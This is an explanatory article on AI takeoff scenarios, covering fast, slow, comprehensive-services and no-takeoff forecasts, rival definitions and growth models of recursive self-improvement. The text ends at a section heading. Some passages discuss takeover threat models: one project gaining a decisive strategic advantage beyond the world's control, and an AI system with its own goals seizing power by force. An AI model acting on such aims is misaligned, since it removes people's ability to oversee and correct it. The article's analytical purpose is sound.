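# AI takeoff scenarios: fast takeoff, slow takeoff, comprehensive AI services, no takeoff, and the possibilities between and beyond them

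## What takeoff means and the four standard scenarios

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability or effects on the world. Researchers usually place its start at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people at most cognitive work, and its end at superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive field. They disagree about how long takeoff would last, and some doubt it will happen. Speed matters, according to Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), because a faster takeoff leaves less time to notice danger and to study AI systems that resemble the dangerous ones. It also raises the chance that one actor gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else.

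In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965), the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed every human at such work could design even better machines. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make (passage reprinted in Gizmodo).

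A timeline is a forecast of how long it will take to reach a given milestone, while takeoff concerns the pace of progress afterwards. A forecaster could expect AGI in 2060 and superintelligence a week later, or AGI next year and superintelligence in 2060. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI catastrophe now expect AGI soon but any transformation of the physical world much later. Timelines and takeoff also influence each other. Davidson notes that if the training effort AGI requires stays fixed, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner, because the weaker systems along the way do more to speed up AI research.

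Diffusion, the spread of an existing capability through firms, governments and daily life, is a separate matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2026) distinguishes three stages. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then firms build the capability into products and workflows. Finally, productivity, labour markets or national security measurably change. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

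### The four scenarios

In a fast takeoff, or "foom", a single AI project pulls far ahead within minutes to months, and the rest of the world can no longer control what the project has built. The world looks fairly ordinary until shortly beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for this scenario against the economist Robin Hanson in a 2008 blog debate, which Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought a slow transition was the least likely kind.

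In a slow takeoff, AI changes the economy as it improves, rival projects stay fairly close together, and the world is already strange by the time anyone builds AGI. Hanson argued for a similar scenario in 2008, using the agricultural and industrial revolutions as models. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the best-known version in 2018. Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect an intelligence explosion, according to a table on Issa Rice's wiki, *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, but they disagree about how much the world changes first and whether one project gets massively ahead.

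The engineer Eric Drexler proposed the comprehensive AI services (CAIS) scenario, in which developers build a growing collection of AI services, each for a bounded task. These specialised services outperform any single system that tries to do everything. AI research is one of the tasks, so progress speeds up further progress across the whole collection without any individual system having to rewrite itself.

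In the no-takeoff scenario, AI stalls, keeps improving without accelerating, or becomes very capable but leaves the economy much as it was. No single person proposed this scenario. Its name comes from Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), which lists the meanings of "takeoff" then in use. Barnett applied the name to the belief that world economic growth will not accelerate to a very high level, perhaps above 30% a year, after AI is developed. There could still be no takeoff in this sense even if somebody built a superintelligent computer. Barnett named the philosopher William MacAskill as a notable sceptic of takeoff.

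### Competing definitions and their thresholds

Bostrom measured takeoff in clock time. His clock starts when a system is roughly human-level and stops at "strong" superintelligence, which he set very high: an intelligence vastly greater than that of all present-day humanity combined. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* gives his three classes:

- fast takeoff lasts minutes to days;
- moderate takeoff lasts months or years;
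- slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries.

Other writers also classify takeoff by how long it lasts but set different thresholds, so two people who expect the same number of months can disagree on whether to call it fast or slow. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counted days, weeks and months as fast, and years or decades as slow. They also allowed a different endpoint, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. Sarma, later the lead author on the RAND study, used only two classes in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017): a hard takeoff of minutes, hours or days, and a soft one of perhaps many months or years. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes slow takeoff as improvement over months or years, which Bostrom calls moderate.

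Christiano's test uses world output rather than progress in the laboratory. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if output doubles in one year without an earlier four-year doubling. For comparison, the most recent doubling in Davidson's historical table, which ends in 2019, took 19 years. If output never doubles within a year, neither label really applies, and Barnett classified that case as "no takeoff".

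Davidson measures departures from the economic trend in two other ways. First, he divides each doubling time of world output by the next, so a sequence of 24 years, 8 years, 2 years and 1 year gives ratios of 3, 4 and 2. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. The five doublings since 1913 all had ratios below 2, though he cites work by the research group AI Impacts suggesting a ratio above 4 around the agricultural revolution. His second measure is the time it takes annual growth to climb from 5% to 20%. At 5% something unusual is already happening, and at 20% he expects people to struggle to keep up.

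Davidson uses a third measure for capability itself, the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. This interval ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins, which is easy to miss when comparing forecasts of "takeoff" in years.

Barnett favoured the idea of a "continuous" takeoff, in which powerful AI arrives roughly when an extrapolation of past progress would have predicted. He conceded that whether a change counts as continuous depends on which period one extrapolates from. An economist who extrapolated the growth of the 1700s, for example, would have missed the Industrial Revolution. Tobias Baumann's proposal, also on Barnett's list, tracks how quickly autonomous AI systems increase their share of world economic activity. Baumann avoids thresholds such as "human-level"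 because, he argues, AI will probably surpass people in some fields long before others.

Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by the speed of progress in physical technology, rather than by progress inside AI labs or by economic statistics. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress those fields would make in each calendar year, measured at their average pace over the last 20 years or so.

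People who expect a fast takeoff think software will improve itself for some months with little physical change, and then centuries' worth of technology will arrive within months, weeks or even days. People who expect a slow takeoff think the feedback loop also needs machines that do the physical work behind AI, such as making chips. They therefore expect a more gradual acceleration, with physical signs of it appearing before AI can fully automate science, but they still expect the world to become unrecognisable within years. People who expect no takeoff think AI would speed up research modestly or only keep it from slowing down.

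### One trajectory under each definition

A hypothetical example illustrates the differences. A laboratory builds AGI at the start of year 1 and has superintelligence, in Bostrom's strong sense, 18 months later. World output keeps growing at its previous rate of 3% in year 1, then grows by 5%, 10%, 20% and 45% in years 2 to 5. It therefore doubles over those four years (1.05 × 1.10 × 1.20 × 1.45 is about 2.01), and it doubles again in year 6 alone. For Cotra's yardstick, suppose that physical technology is still advancing at its old pace when superintelligence arrives, and that it makes thirty years of progress during year 6.

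| Definition | Reading | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: clock time to superintelligence | 18 months | Moderate |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord: the same, two classes | 18 months | Between fast and slow |
| Sarma: the same, two classes | 18 months | Soft |
| CeSIA: the same, looser classes | 18 months | Slow |
| Christiano: four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | Years 2–5, then year 6 | Slow |
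| Davidson: ratio of successive doubling times | About 6, then 4 | Fast |
| Davidson: growth from 5% to 20% | Year 2 to year 4 | About two years |
| Barnett: growth above 30% in a year | 45% in year 5 | Takeoff occurs |
| Cotra: years of physical progress per year | 1, rising to 30 in year 6 | Slow |

Christiano's and Davidson's labels conflict, which is odd because both are based on the same output figures. At 3% growth, output takes about 23 years to double. In this history, the doubling time falls to four years and then directly to one, which just passes Christiano's test for slow takeoff but exactly meets Davidson's threshold for "fast". Judging whether the path is continuous in Barnett's sense would require knowing how AI was progressing before year 1.

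Changing one fact at a time shows what each definition depends on. If superintelligence had come after two days instead of 18 months and output had followed the same path, Bostrom's label would change to fast and Christiano's would stay slow. If governments had kept the new systems out of the economy for twenty years, every economic date in the table would change, but Bostrom's label would stay the same.

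### The trouble with the word "slow"

Most people who predict a "slow" takeoff still expect fast change. Barnett points out that Hanson thinks AI could make the world economy double on a timescale of months. CeSIA reports that Christiano describes slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but "10x-100x faster", which would mean between 18 months and 15 years if the original lasted about 150 years. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post from Astral Codex Ten, discusses Davidson's estimate that it will take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. The post compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous from one millimetre to the next but still very steep.

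*A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses simple arithmetic to show how abrupt a path can be and still pass Christiano's test. It assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 1, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output rises from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01, so the total almost doubled over those four years. A little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, which makes this a slow takeoff. But the total grows by roughly 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% in those four years, and about two-thirds of the gain comes in the last one.

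The word "slow" may even be misleading. A post on the forum LessWrong, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, argues that a smooth takeoff could well finish at an earlier date than a sharp one, because AI would help build better AI throughout rather than only near the end. The post raises the concern that policymakers will take "slow" to mean "far off", and suggests the terms "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead.

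Replies to the post pointed out problems with those pairs too. With steady scaling, AI could progress smoothly from useful to superhuman in a short time, so smoothness and duration need separate words. "Soft" still suggests that ordinary people would have time to adjust. And one person uses "slow" to mean more than ten years and another more than six months. The soundest suggestion in the replies seems to be naming a start, an end and the number of months or years between them. But "slow takeoff" is now so common that readers of this literature have to learn it anyway.

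### Capability gain and visible change

In a 2017 note, Sarma used "takeoff speed" to mean the rate at which AI systems' intelligence changes, and pointed out that the world around them may change at a very different rate. The image of an explosion tends to hide this distinction. Sarma also argued that a hard takeoff would disrupt society less than a soft one, because more intelligent systems would act with more skill and foresight. Unlike the distinction, this conclusion depends entirely on his assumption that the designers had given the systems the right goals.

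Davidson separates "capabilities takeoff speed" from "impact takeoff speed" for the same reason, and describes how either can be faster than the other. Capabilities could take off quickly but have a slow impact if regulation and safety concerns keep very capable AI out of most industries and ease only over decades. Or capabilities could improve gradually for years while the rules hold, until an AI system with its own goals seizes power by force and the impact comes all at once. Physical limits can also restrain impact. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold if the stock of machines and buildings and the level of technology stay fixed.

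The historical evidence on how long the gap would last is mixed. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after firms first adopted electricity. They contrast this with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller step than reorganising a factory, so ChatGPT's growth is weak evidence about deep economic change. But the factory precedent may mislead too, since a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike electricity, could help people work out how to install it.

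If the gap is wide, the economic definitions date takeoff well after the capabilities arrive. In the invented history above, the laboratory has superintelligence for two and a half years before the start of the first year in which world growth passes 30%. Davidson warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities exist. He therefore reports growth figures but puts most weight on his capability measures, though he admits that nobody can yet measure most of them directly.

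## The feedback loop behind the scenarios

A single description of AI research can produce a fast takeoff, a slow one or none at all, depending on the numbers that go into it. Bostrom gave an early version in *Superintelligence*, where he wrote the speed at which a system's intelligence grows as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, whether people or the system itself supply it. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, works through the simplest cases, in which a system puts a constant share of its intelligence into improving itself. If recalcitrance stays constant, a system twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, so its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster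 still. But if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the added resistance offsets the added effort, and the system gains roughly the same amount each year. According to the critique, Bostrom does not mention this last case, in which there is no intelligence explosion.

So the outcome depends on how recalcitrance changes, but recalcitrance has no obvious unit. Later models replace it with quantities researchers can at least try to estimate.

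### The research law

Most of these models borrow a law of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = c·A^(1−β)·L^λ

- A is the level of technology. Here it stands for the efficiency of AI software, so at A = 2 the same chips do twice as much work as at A = 1.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- L is research labour, the number of researchers or their equivalent.
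- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5 they make it only about 41% faster, because they duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0 a fixed workforce can keep A growing exponentially. At β = 1 it adds only the same absolute amount each year.
- c is a constant that sets the units.

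Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c·L^λ/A^β. With a fixed human workforce, the numerator stays constant while the denominator rises, so growth slows. To keep the growth rate steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so each doubling of the workforce is enough to maintain that rate through λ/β doublings of efficiency. This ratio is the returns to research, r. Diminishing returns are normal. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed many more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress.

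Now let AI do the research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the labour supply as L = C·A, where C is the amount of computing power, or "compute", that runs the automated researchers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Putting C·A in place of L, and holding C fixed, makes dA/dt proportional to A^(1+λ−β). The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and there are three cases:

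- If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, and growth speeds up as A rises.
- If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth stays exponential.
- If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and growth slows down.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the case above 1 "self-sustaining acceleration" and the case below 1 "fizzling out". (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. The threshold is 1 on his definition too, but his values of r are not comparable with the ones here.)

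### The same law with three values of r

Suppose β = 1 and the first doubling of software efficiency after AI takes over the research takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it, which is about 0.71 times as long if r = 1.5 and 1.23 times as long if r = 0.7.

| | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
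| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 18.2 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 22.4 months |
| First ten together (about 1,000-fold) | 40 months | 10 years | 30 years |
| All doublings, without end | 41 months | No limit | No limit |

All three paths look the same for the first year. At r = 1.5, the thousandfold gain takes a little over three years, and the last five of the ten doublings take only six months. At r = 0.7, the same gain takes a generation, which few people would call a takeoff.

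The starting pace matters as much as r. If the first doubling took one month instead of twelve, the whole r = 1.5 sequence would fit into three and a half months, which is a fast takeoff on most definitions. With a slower start, or an r only just above 1, the same law describes a slow takeoff. The law has no term for who does the research, so L could be one agent running in many copies or Drexler's collection of specialised services. Chan and colleagues work through an example with an r of about 1.4, a rough estimate from past software progress, and a first doubling of 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress is ten times faster than at the start.

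With β = 1, the r = 1.5 column requires λ = 1.5, so doubling the number of researchers would make progress nearly three times as fast. Jones's law, however, normally caps λ at 1. Chan and colleagues' figures also exceed this cap, with a λ of 1.4. Setting λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5 respects the cap and keeps r at 1.5, but each doubling then takes 84% as long as the last, and the full sequence takes about 75 months instead of 41. The cap can also be respected by assuming that better software makes automated researchers more skilled as well as more numerous, so that doubling A more than doubles effective labour. Either way, r alone shows whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how long the doublings take.

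An r below 1 also doesn't rule out a burst of progress, because the workforce could jump at the moment of automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as current systems, while the leading companies employ thousands of people. With a much smaller, tenfold jump, at r = 0.7 and β = 1, progress immediately becomes five times as fast and then slows. It returns to its old pace only after efficiency has risen about 215-fold, which takes just under four years instead of the almost eight it would take at the old pace. An observer in the first year of such a burst could easily mistake it for an explosion.

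The law is also vague about what A measures. If A measures efficiency, the model strictly describes a growing number of equally capable researchers, and Ord says "labour explosion" would be a better name for this than "intelligence explosion". Chan and colleagues also consider the case where software progress makes each AI system more capable instead of cheaper to run. The same equation then holds only if effective labour rises in proportion to A, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

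### Experiments need compute as well as labour

A researcher with an idea for training AI more efficiently usually has to test it, and testing uses chips. If the supply of chips is fixed, a larger automated workforce may spend its time waiting for them. This is the compute-bottleneck argument against an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. The argument is weaker the more that thinking can replace experiments.

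Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. A laboratory might have ten researchers and enough chips for ten experiments a month. If the work always requires exactly one researcher per experiment, hiring ninety more people achieves nothing, and the elasticity is zero. But if the extra people can design better experiments, discard weak ideas before testing them or learn as much from smaller tests, labour partly replaces compute and the elasticity is higher. The table shows how total research effort changes when labour and compute start with equal weight and compute stays fixed.

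| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no number of automated researchers can more than double the effort, and any value below 1 sets some ceiling. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become so much easier to find as software improves that a constant human workforce would eventually produce one without AI. They find this fairly implausible. Above 1, the condition for an explosion is again r > 1.

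At exactly 1, the number to compare with 1 is r multiplied by labour's share of the research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a share of 70%, based on labour's share of American research and development spending. In the worked example, that cuts r from 1.5 to 1.05. Each doubling is then only about 3% shorter than the last, and the full sequence takes 29 years instead of 41 months. With even this fairly mild dependence on compute, growth in the steepest column of the earlier table looks like ordinary exponential growth for a long time.

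Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity with 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per employee, which implies an elasticity of 2.58 and no bottleneck. But the largest models also grew, so a realistic experiment needed more compute each year. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the largest models, rather than raw compute, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would imply a complete bottleneck.

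Neither number is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio they took from one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the near-zero estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the decade. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute that year for final training runs and 90% for experiments, which is hard to reconcile with the press report.

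The disagreement is about whether small experiments are informative. Better software cannot remove the bottleneck by itself, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion. Better extrapolation could remove it, because a laboratory that can predict a large model's behaviour from a test one-thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many useful tests. Automated researchers might keep improving at such predictions. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, though such small tests may reveal little about what works in the largest models.

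### Physical limits and generation time

At r = 1.5, the simple law implies infinite efficiency after 41 months. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord is not sure anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Silicon chips, neural networks and training data all have limits, and r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches them. If the limits left room for only three doublings, the r = 1.5 sequence would end after about 26 months, with software eight times as efficient as at the start.

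Ord's main result concerns a different limit, the time each cycle of the loop takes. Under the law, every improvement feeds back into research instantly. In practice, a laboratory has to train a new system before that system can do research, and Chan and colleagues say training runs can take three months or more. Ord calls the length of one cycle the "generation time", a term from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

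He argues that if every cycle takes at least some minimum time, however small, only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite improvement, so A is still finite on that date, no matter how large the improvements are. A vertical asymptote therefore requires the generation time to approach zero, and quickly enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite period.

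Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AI did all the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of computer speed took two years, the AI researchers would then run twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, the one after in half a year, and so on, so that speed would reach infinity at the end of year four. Shrinking cycles do not always produce such an asymptote. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so speed would never reach infinity in a finite time.

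Ord thinks the literature has neglected a class of paths that grow faster than exponentially but never reach an asymptote. Suppose each cycle takes three months and squares the value of A. Starting from 2, A reaches 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 by the end of the first year. This is faster than any exponential because the growth rate itself keeps rising, yet A is finite on every future date. In a model without separate cycles, dA/dt = A·log(A) has the same property, and its solution is an exponential of an exponential. Such paths never appear under the power law of the previous sections, where all growth faster than exponential reaches an asymptote. Ord considers them the default form of explosive growth once cycles take time.

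Generation time is different from doubling time. One three-month cycle can bring several doublings, so A could still double every month. Ord's result therefore rules out the infinite end of the worked example but leaves its early doublings possible. He expects an explosion to start with growth at the pace of human research, accelerate as AI shortens the cycle, settle into a much faster but steady exponential once the cycle can shrink no further, and finally plateau. He doesn't think this makes the process safe. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, with no acceleration afterwards, each year would bring a decade of progress.

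### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's 2023 report, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, put the feedback loop into a numerical model of the whole economy. He describes its workings in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. The central quantity is effective compute, the arithmetic that goes into training a system multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. An algorithm that needs a tenth of the arithmetic counts as ten times the compute. The model then runs as follows:

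1. Choose how much arithmetic it would take to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020. Davidson's median was 10^36 operations.
2. Choose how much less effective compute is enough for AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. His best guess was 10,000 times less. Systems that can do 30% or 60% of tasks fall in between.
3. Let spending on chips, software research and training runs rise as AI becomes more valuable, and use growth laws like Jones's to turn research spending into better hardware and software.
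4. As training runs pass each level, let AI take over the corresponding share of tasks, including tasks in hardware and software research. This speeds up step 3.
5. Repeat until the largest training run reaches the requirement for AGI.

An older forecasting model, *Bio Anchors*, had steps 1 and 5 but treated progress in algorithms and hardware as steady trends, so it contained no feedback loop. In Davidson's version, the loop starts well before full automation. He guessed that AI research would go about 1.3 times as fast with 20% of its cognitive tasks automated, and about 1.8 times as fast with 40% automated. In his simulations, automation shortened the time from 20% to 100% automation by a factor of about 2.5.

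The 10,000-fold gap matters so much because its size affects how long takeoff lasts. Davidson expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. Crossing the gap would take nearly six years at the slower rate and two at the faster. As evidence for a smaller gap, he compared humans with chimpanzees. Human brains have about three times as many synapses, which might correspond to only ten times the training compute, and chimpanzees perhaps could not do even 20% of human tasks. In support of a larger gap, he argued that AI is much better at some tasks than others, so it may do the easiest fifth long before the rest. Machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most worked in agriculture, without getting close to all of them.

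His probabilities, on the condition that AGI arrives by 2100, were these:

| Time from 20% to 100% of tasks | Tasks across the economy | Tasks in AI research only | Across the economy, if AGI needs 100,000 times less compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | Not given | Not given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

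Takeoff looks slower when measured by the automation of AI research alone, because Davidson expected AI to automate research early. By the time AI could do 20% of tasks in the economy, it would already be doing more than 20% of AI research, so progress would already be fast. In the model, if the difficulty of AGI is held fixed, a takeoff two years shorter means AGI arrives about three years later.

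Davidson called these probabilities "not robust", and they reflect his views in 2023, when he thought that AI could not readily automate even 1% of cognitive tasks and that AGI was unlikely by 2030. The last column of the table shows how strongly his answer depends on the first input, which was largely a judgement call.

### What later models changed

Several later models leave out hardware and the wider economy and start from the point where AI does all the software research. This gives the simple law with r, which has far fewer inputs to guess but omits the period of partial automation. Tadepalli (2026) restores that period in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He objects that under the simple law enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one, so some number of first-year computer science students would outperform the best AI researcher alive.

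In Tadepalli's model, efficiency determines how much automated labour the chips can supply, and capability determines which share of research tasks AI can do. People have to do the rest, and those tasks limit how fast research can go. With the degree of substitution between tasks that he uses, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks would raise research output only about sixfold. An explosion requires returns above 1 for efficiency and for capability separately, and the weaker of the two determines the pace. Research never has to be fully automated, though, as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

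Cunningham and colleagues show how an acceleration could be real but temporary. Suppose training a system involves two processes that cost the same, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve, and further progress would depend on improving the other process. They also distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad skills that people pay for in the wider economy. AI could get rapidly better at optimising its own training while improving much more slowly at everything else, which would satisfy r > 1 inside the laboratory without causing much of a takeoff outside it.

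### Loops through software, chip design and chip production

In the expression L = C·A, better software can raise A, and better or more numerous chips can raise C. Feedback can therefore run through software, chip quality or chip quantity, and these three loops differ mainly in how long each cycle takes.

In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, training data or ways of organising research. A developer can use an improvement almost at once on the chips it already owns, though training a new model may take months. Small changes to the tools around a model can take effect within seconds, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

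In the chip-design loop, AI designs chips that do more work. A new design can't improve chips already in use, so it helps only once a factory has made new ones. If the design also needs a new manufacturing technique, the wait is much longer. Ord estimates that developing a successor to today's most advanced lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon, would take decades.

The chip-production loop adds more chips, perhaps of the same design. AI could help by automating factories with robots or by earning money to build new factories. Cunningham and colleagues point out that individual AI companies already run the financial part of this loop by spending their growing revenue on compute. Each trip around the loop is slow because factories, power supplies and machine tools take years to build.

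The loops can also combine. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, growth accelerates if the total strength of the software loop and the loops through investment exceeds 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 fizzles out alone, as in the third column of the worked example, but another 0.4 from investment in chips and data brings the total to 1.1, which is enough for acceleration. That acceleration depends on physical construction, so people would see new factories and power stations long before its steepest part, much as in the slow-takeoff scenario. If software alone had an r above 1, the steepest part could come while the stock of chips had hardly changed.

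## Fast takeoff

At the start of a fast takeoff, one project has an AI system that can do most of the work of its own researchers. The system may be unremarkable at other things, and the project may not have released it. Its abilities then rise steeply. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 version: "Post-criticality, self-improvement reaches superintelligence on a timescale of weeks or less."

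In a fast takeoff, the leader's rise takes less time than rivals need to catch up. Suppose that r, the returns to research, is 1.5 and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes one month. When a rival three months behind begins its first doubling, the leader has just finished its sixth, so the leader's software is 64 times as efficient. If both projects doubled their efficiency only once a year, a three-month lead would make the leader's software 19% more efficient. This arithmetic assumes that the rival can't steal, buy or independently discover what the leader has found.

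Outsiders see little of this while it happens. They may notice only when the project releases something far better than any earlier product, or when the system itself starts acting on the world. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would have reason to develop molecular nanotechnology, or some other very powerful manufacturing technology, because such technology would serve a very wide range of goals.

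*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that people often confuse a steep rise with a sudden jump. Self-improvement would make progress accelerate step by step. Spare hardware or finding a missing insight could cause a discontinuity, a jump far above the earlier trend.

### Recursive self-improvement inside one project

Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission triggers on average slightly less than one more, and grows by itself if each triggers slightly more than one. The threshold between the two is called criticality. An AI system below it would find a few improvements to its own design and run out of ideas, while a system above it would find improvements that lead to still more improvements.

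*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of an effort to map the disagreements about AI risk, gives much the same conditions for a software explosion as the growth models do: further improvements must not become sharply harder to find, physical processes must not hold up research, and AI must be able to improve far beyond the human level. For a single project to have a fast takeoff, the improvements must also stay inside that project.

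Feedback loops are common, but very few run fast enough and far enough to dominate the world. For this reason, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* rejects the argument as it stands, but allows that quantitative models could support it. Researchers have since built growth models that produce explosions under some assumptions, which weakens this objection, though the key inputs to those models remain uncertain.

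### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang exists if the first human-level software needs far fewer chips than are available. Suppose the program needs a thousand chips and its developer has a million. Without further research, the developer can run a thousand copies on the first day, or perhaps one much larger or faster system.

This requires software to arrive last, after the chips have piled up, and the chips to have been doing much less useful work before then. AI Impacts doubts the second premise and compares AI with an audio player. A new player can spread to millions of computers at once, but each copy replaces a slightly worse player, so performance improves only slightly. On this view, copying can only amplify a jump that has some other cause.

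The same reply applies to the argument that training a system takes much more compute than running it, so whoever can train AGI can immediately run a huge number of copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that there could be millions of automated researchers. But if the same chips were running millions of slightly worse researchers the day before, the change is small. The reply is less convincing if the slightly worse researchers needed constant human supervision and the new ones don't, because human supervisors are scarcer than chips.

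AI Impacts makes a related objection to the idea that a much bigger system would be disproportionately better. It argues that if adding hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already have done it.

### A missing insight

The remaining trigger is a discovery that turns a collection of limited abilities into general intelligence. This could happen if only one or two breakthroughs remain, each a large part of the whole problem. It could also happen if earlier progress was like building a machine with a missing gear, which does almost nothing until somebody adds the gear. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives the example of whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular brain. Getting 99% of the way to an emulation presumably doesn't yield 99% of its abilities.

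It's hard to say how many breakthroughs remain, partly because there is no agreed way to count them. The same post provisionally counts three major paradigms in AI so far, and about ten times as many decent-sized advances. It treats fewer than three new paradigms and fewer than ten new advances as "few". It also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who named four missing pieces: language or common sense, cumulative learning, discovering hierarchy, and managing mental activity. Each might turn out to be a series of advances.

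Some people suspect that intelligence is simple because evolution found it fairly quickly, or because the mental moves needed to play Go might cover a large class of other intellectual work. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things without causing a jump. And if deep learning is already the simple idea, every competitor knows it, and the remaining work is mostly hardware and adjustment. An insight would put one project ahead only if it were powerful, discovered late and kept secret. Christiano thinks this is unlikely in a large industry, where many people have already searched for small ideas with big effects.

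### Chimpanzees, humans and evolution

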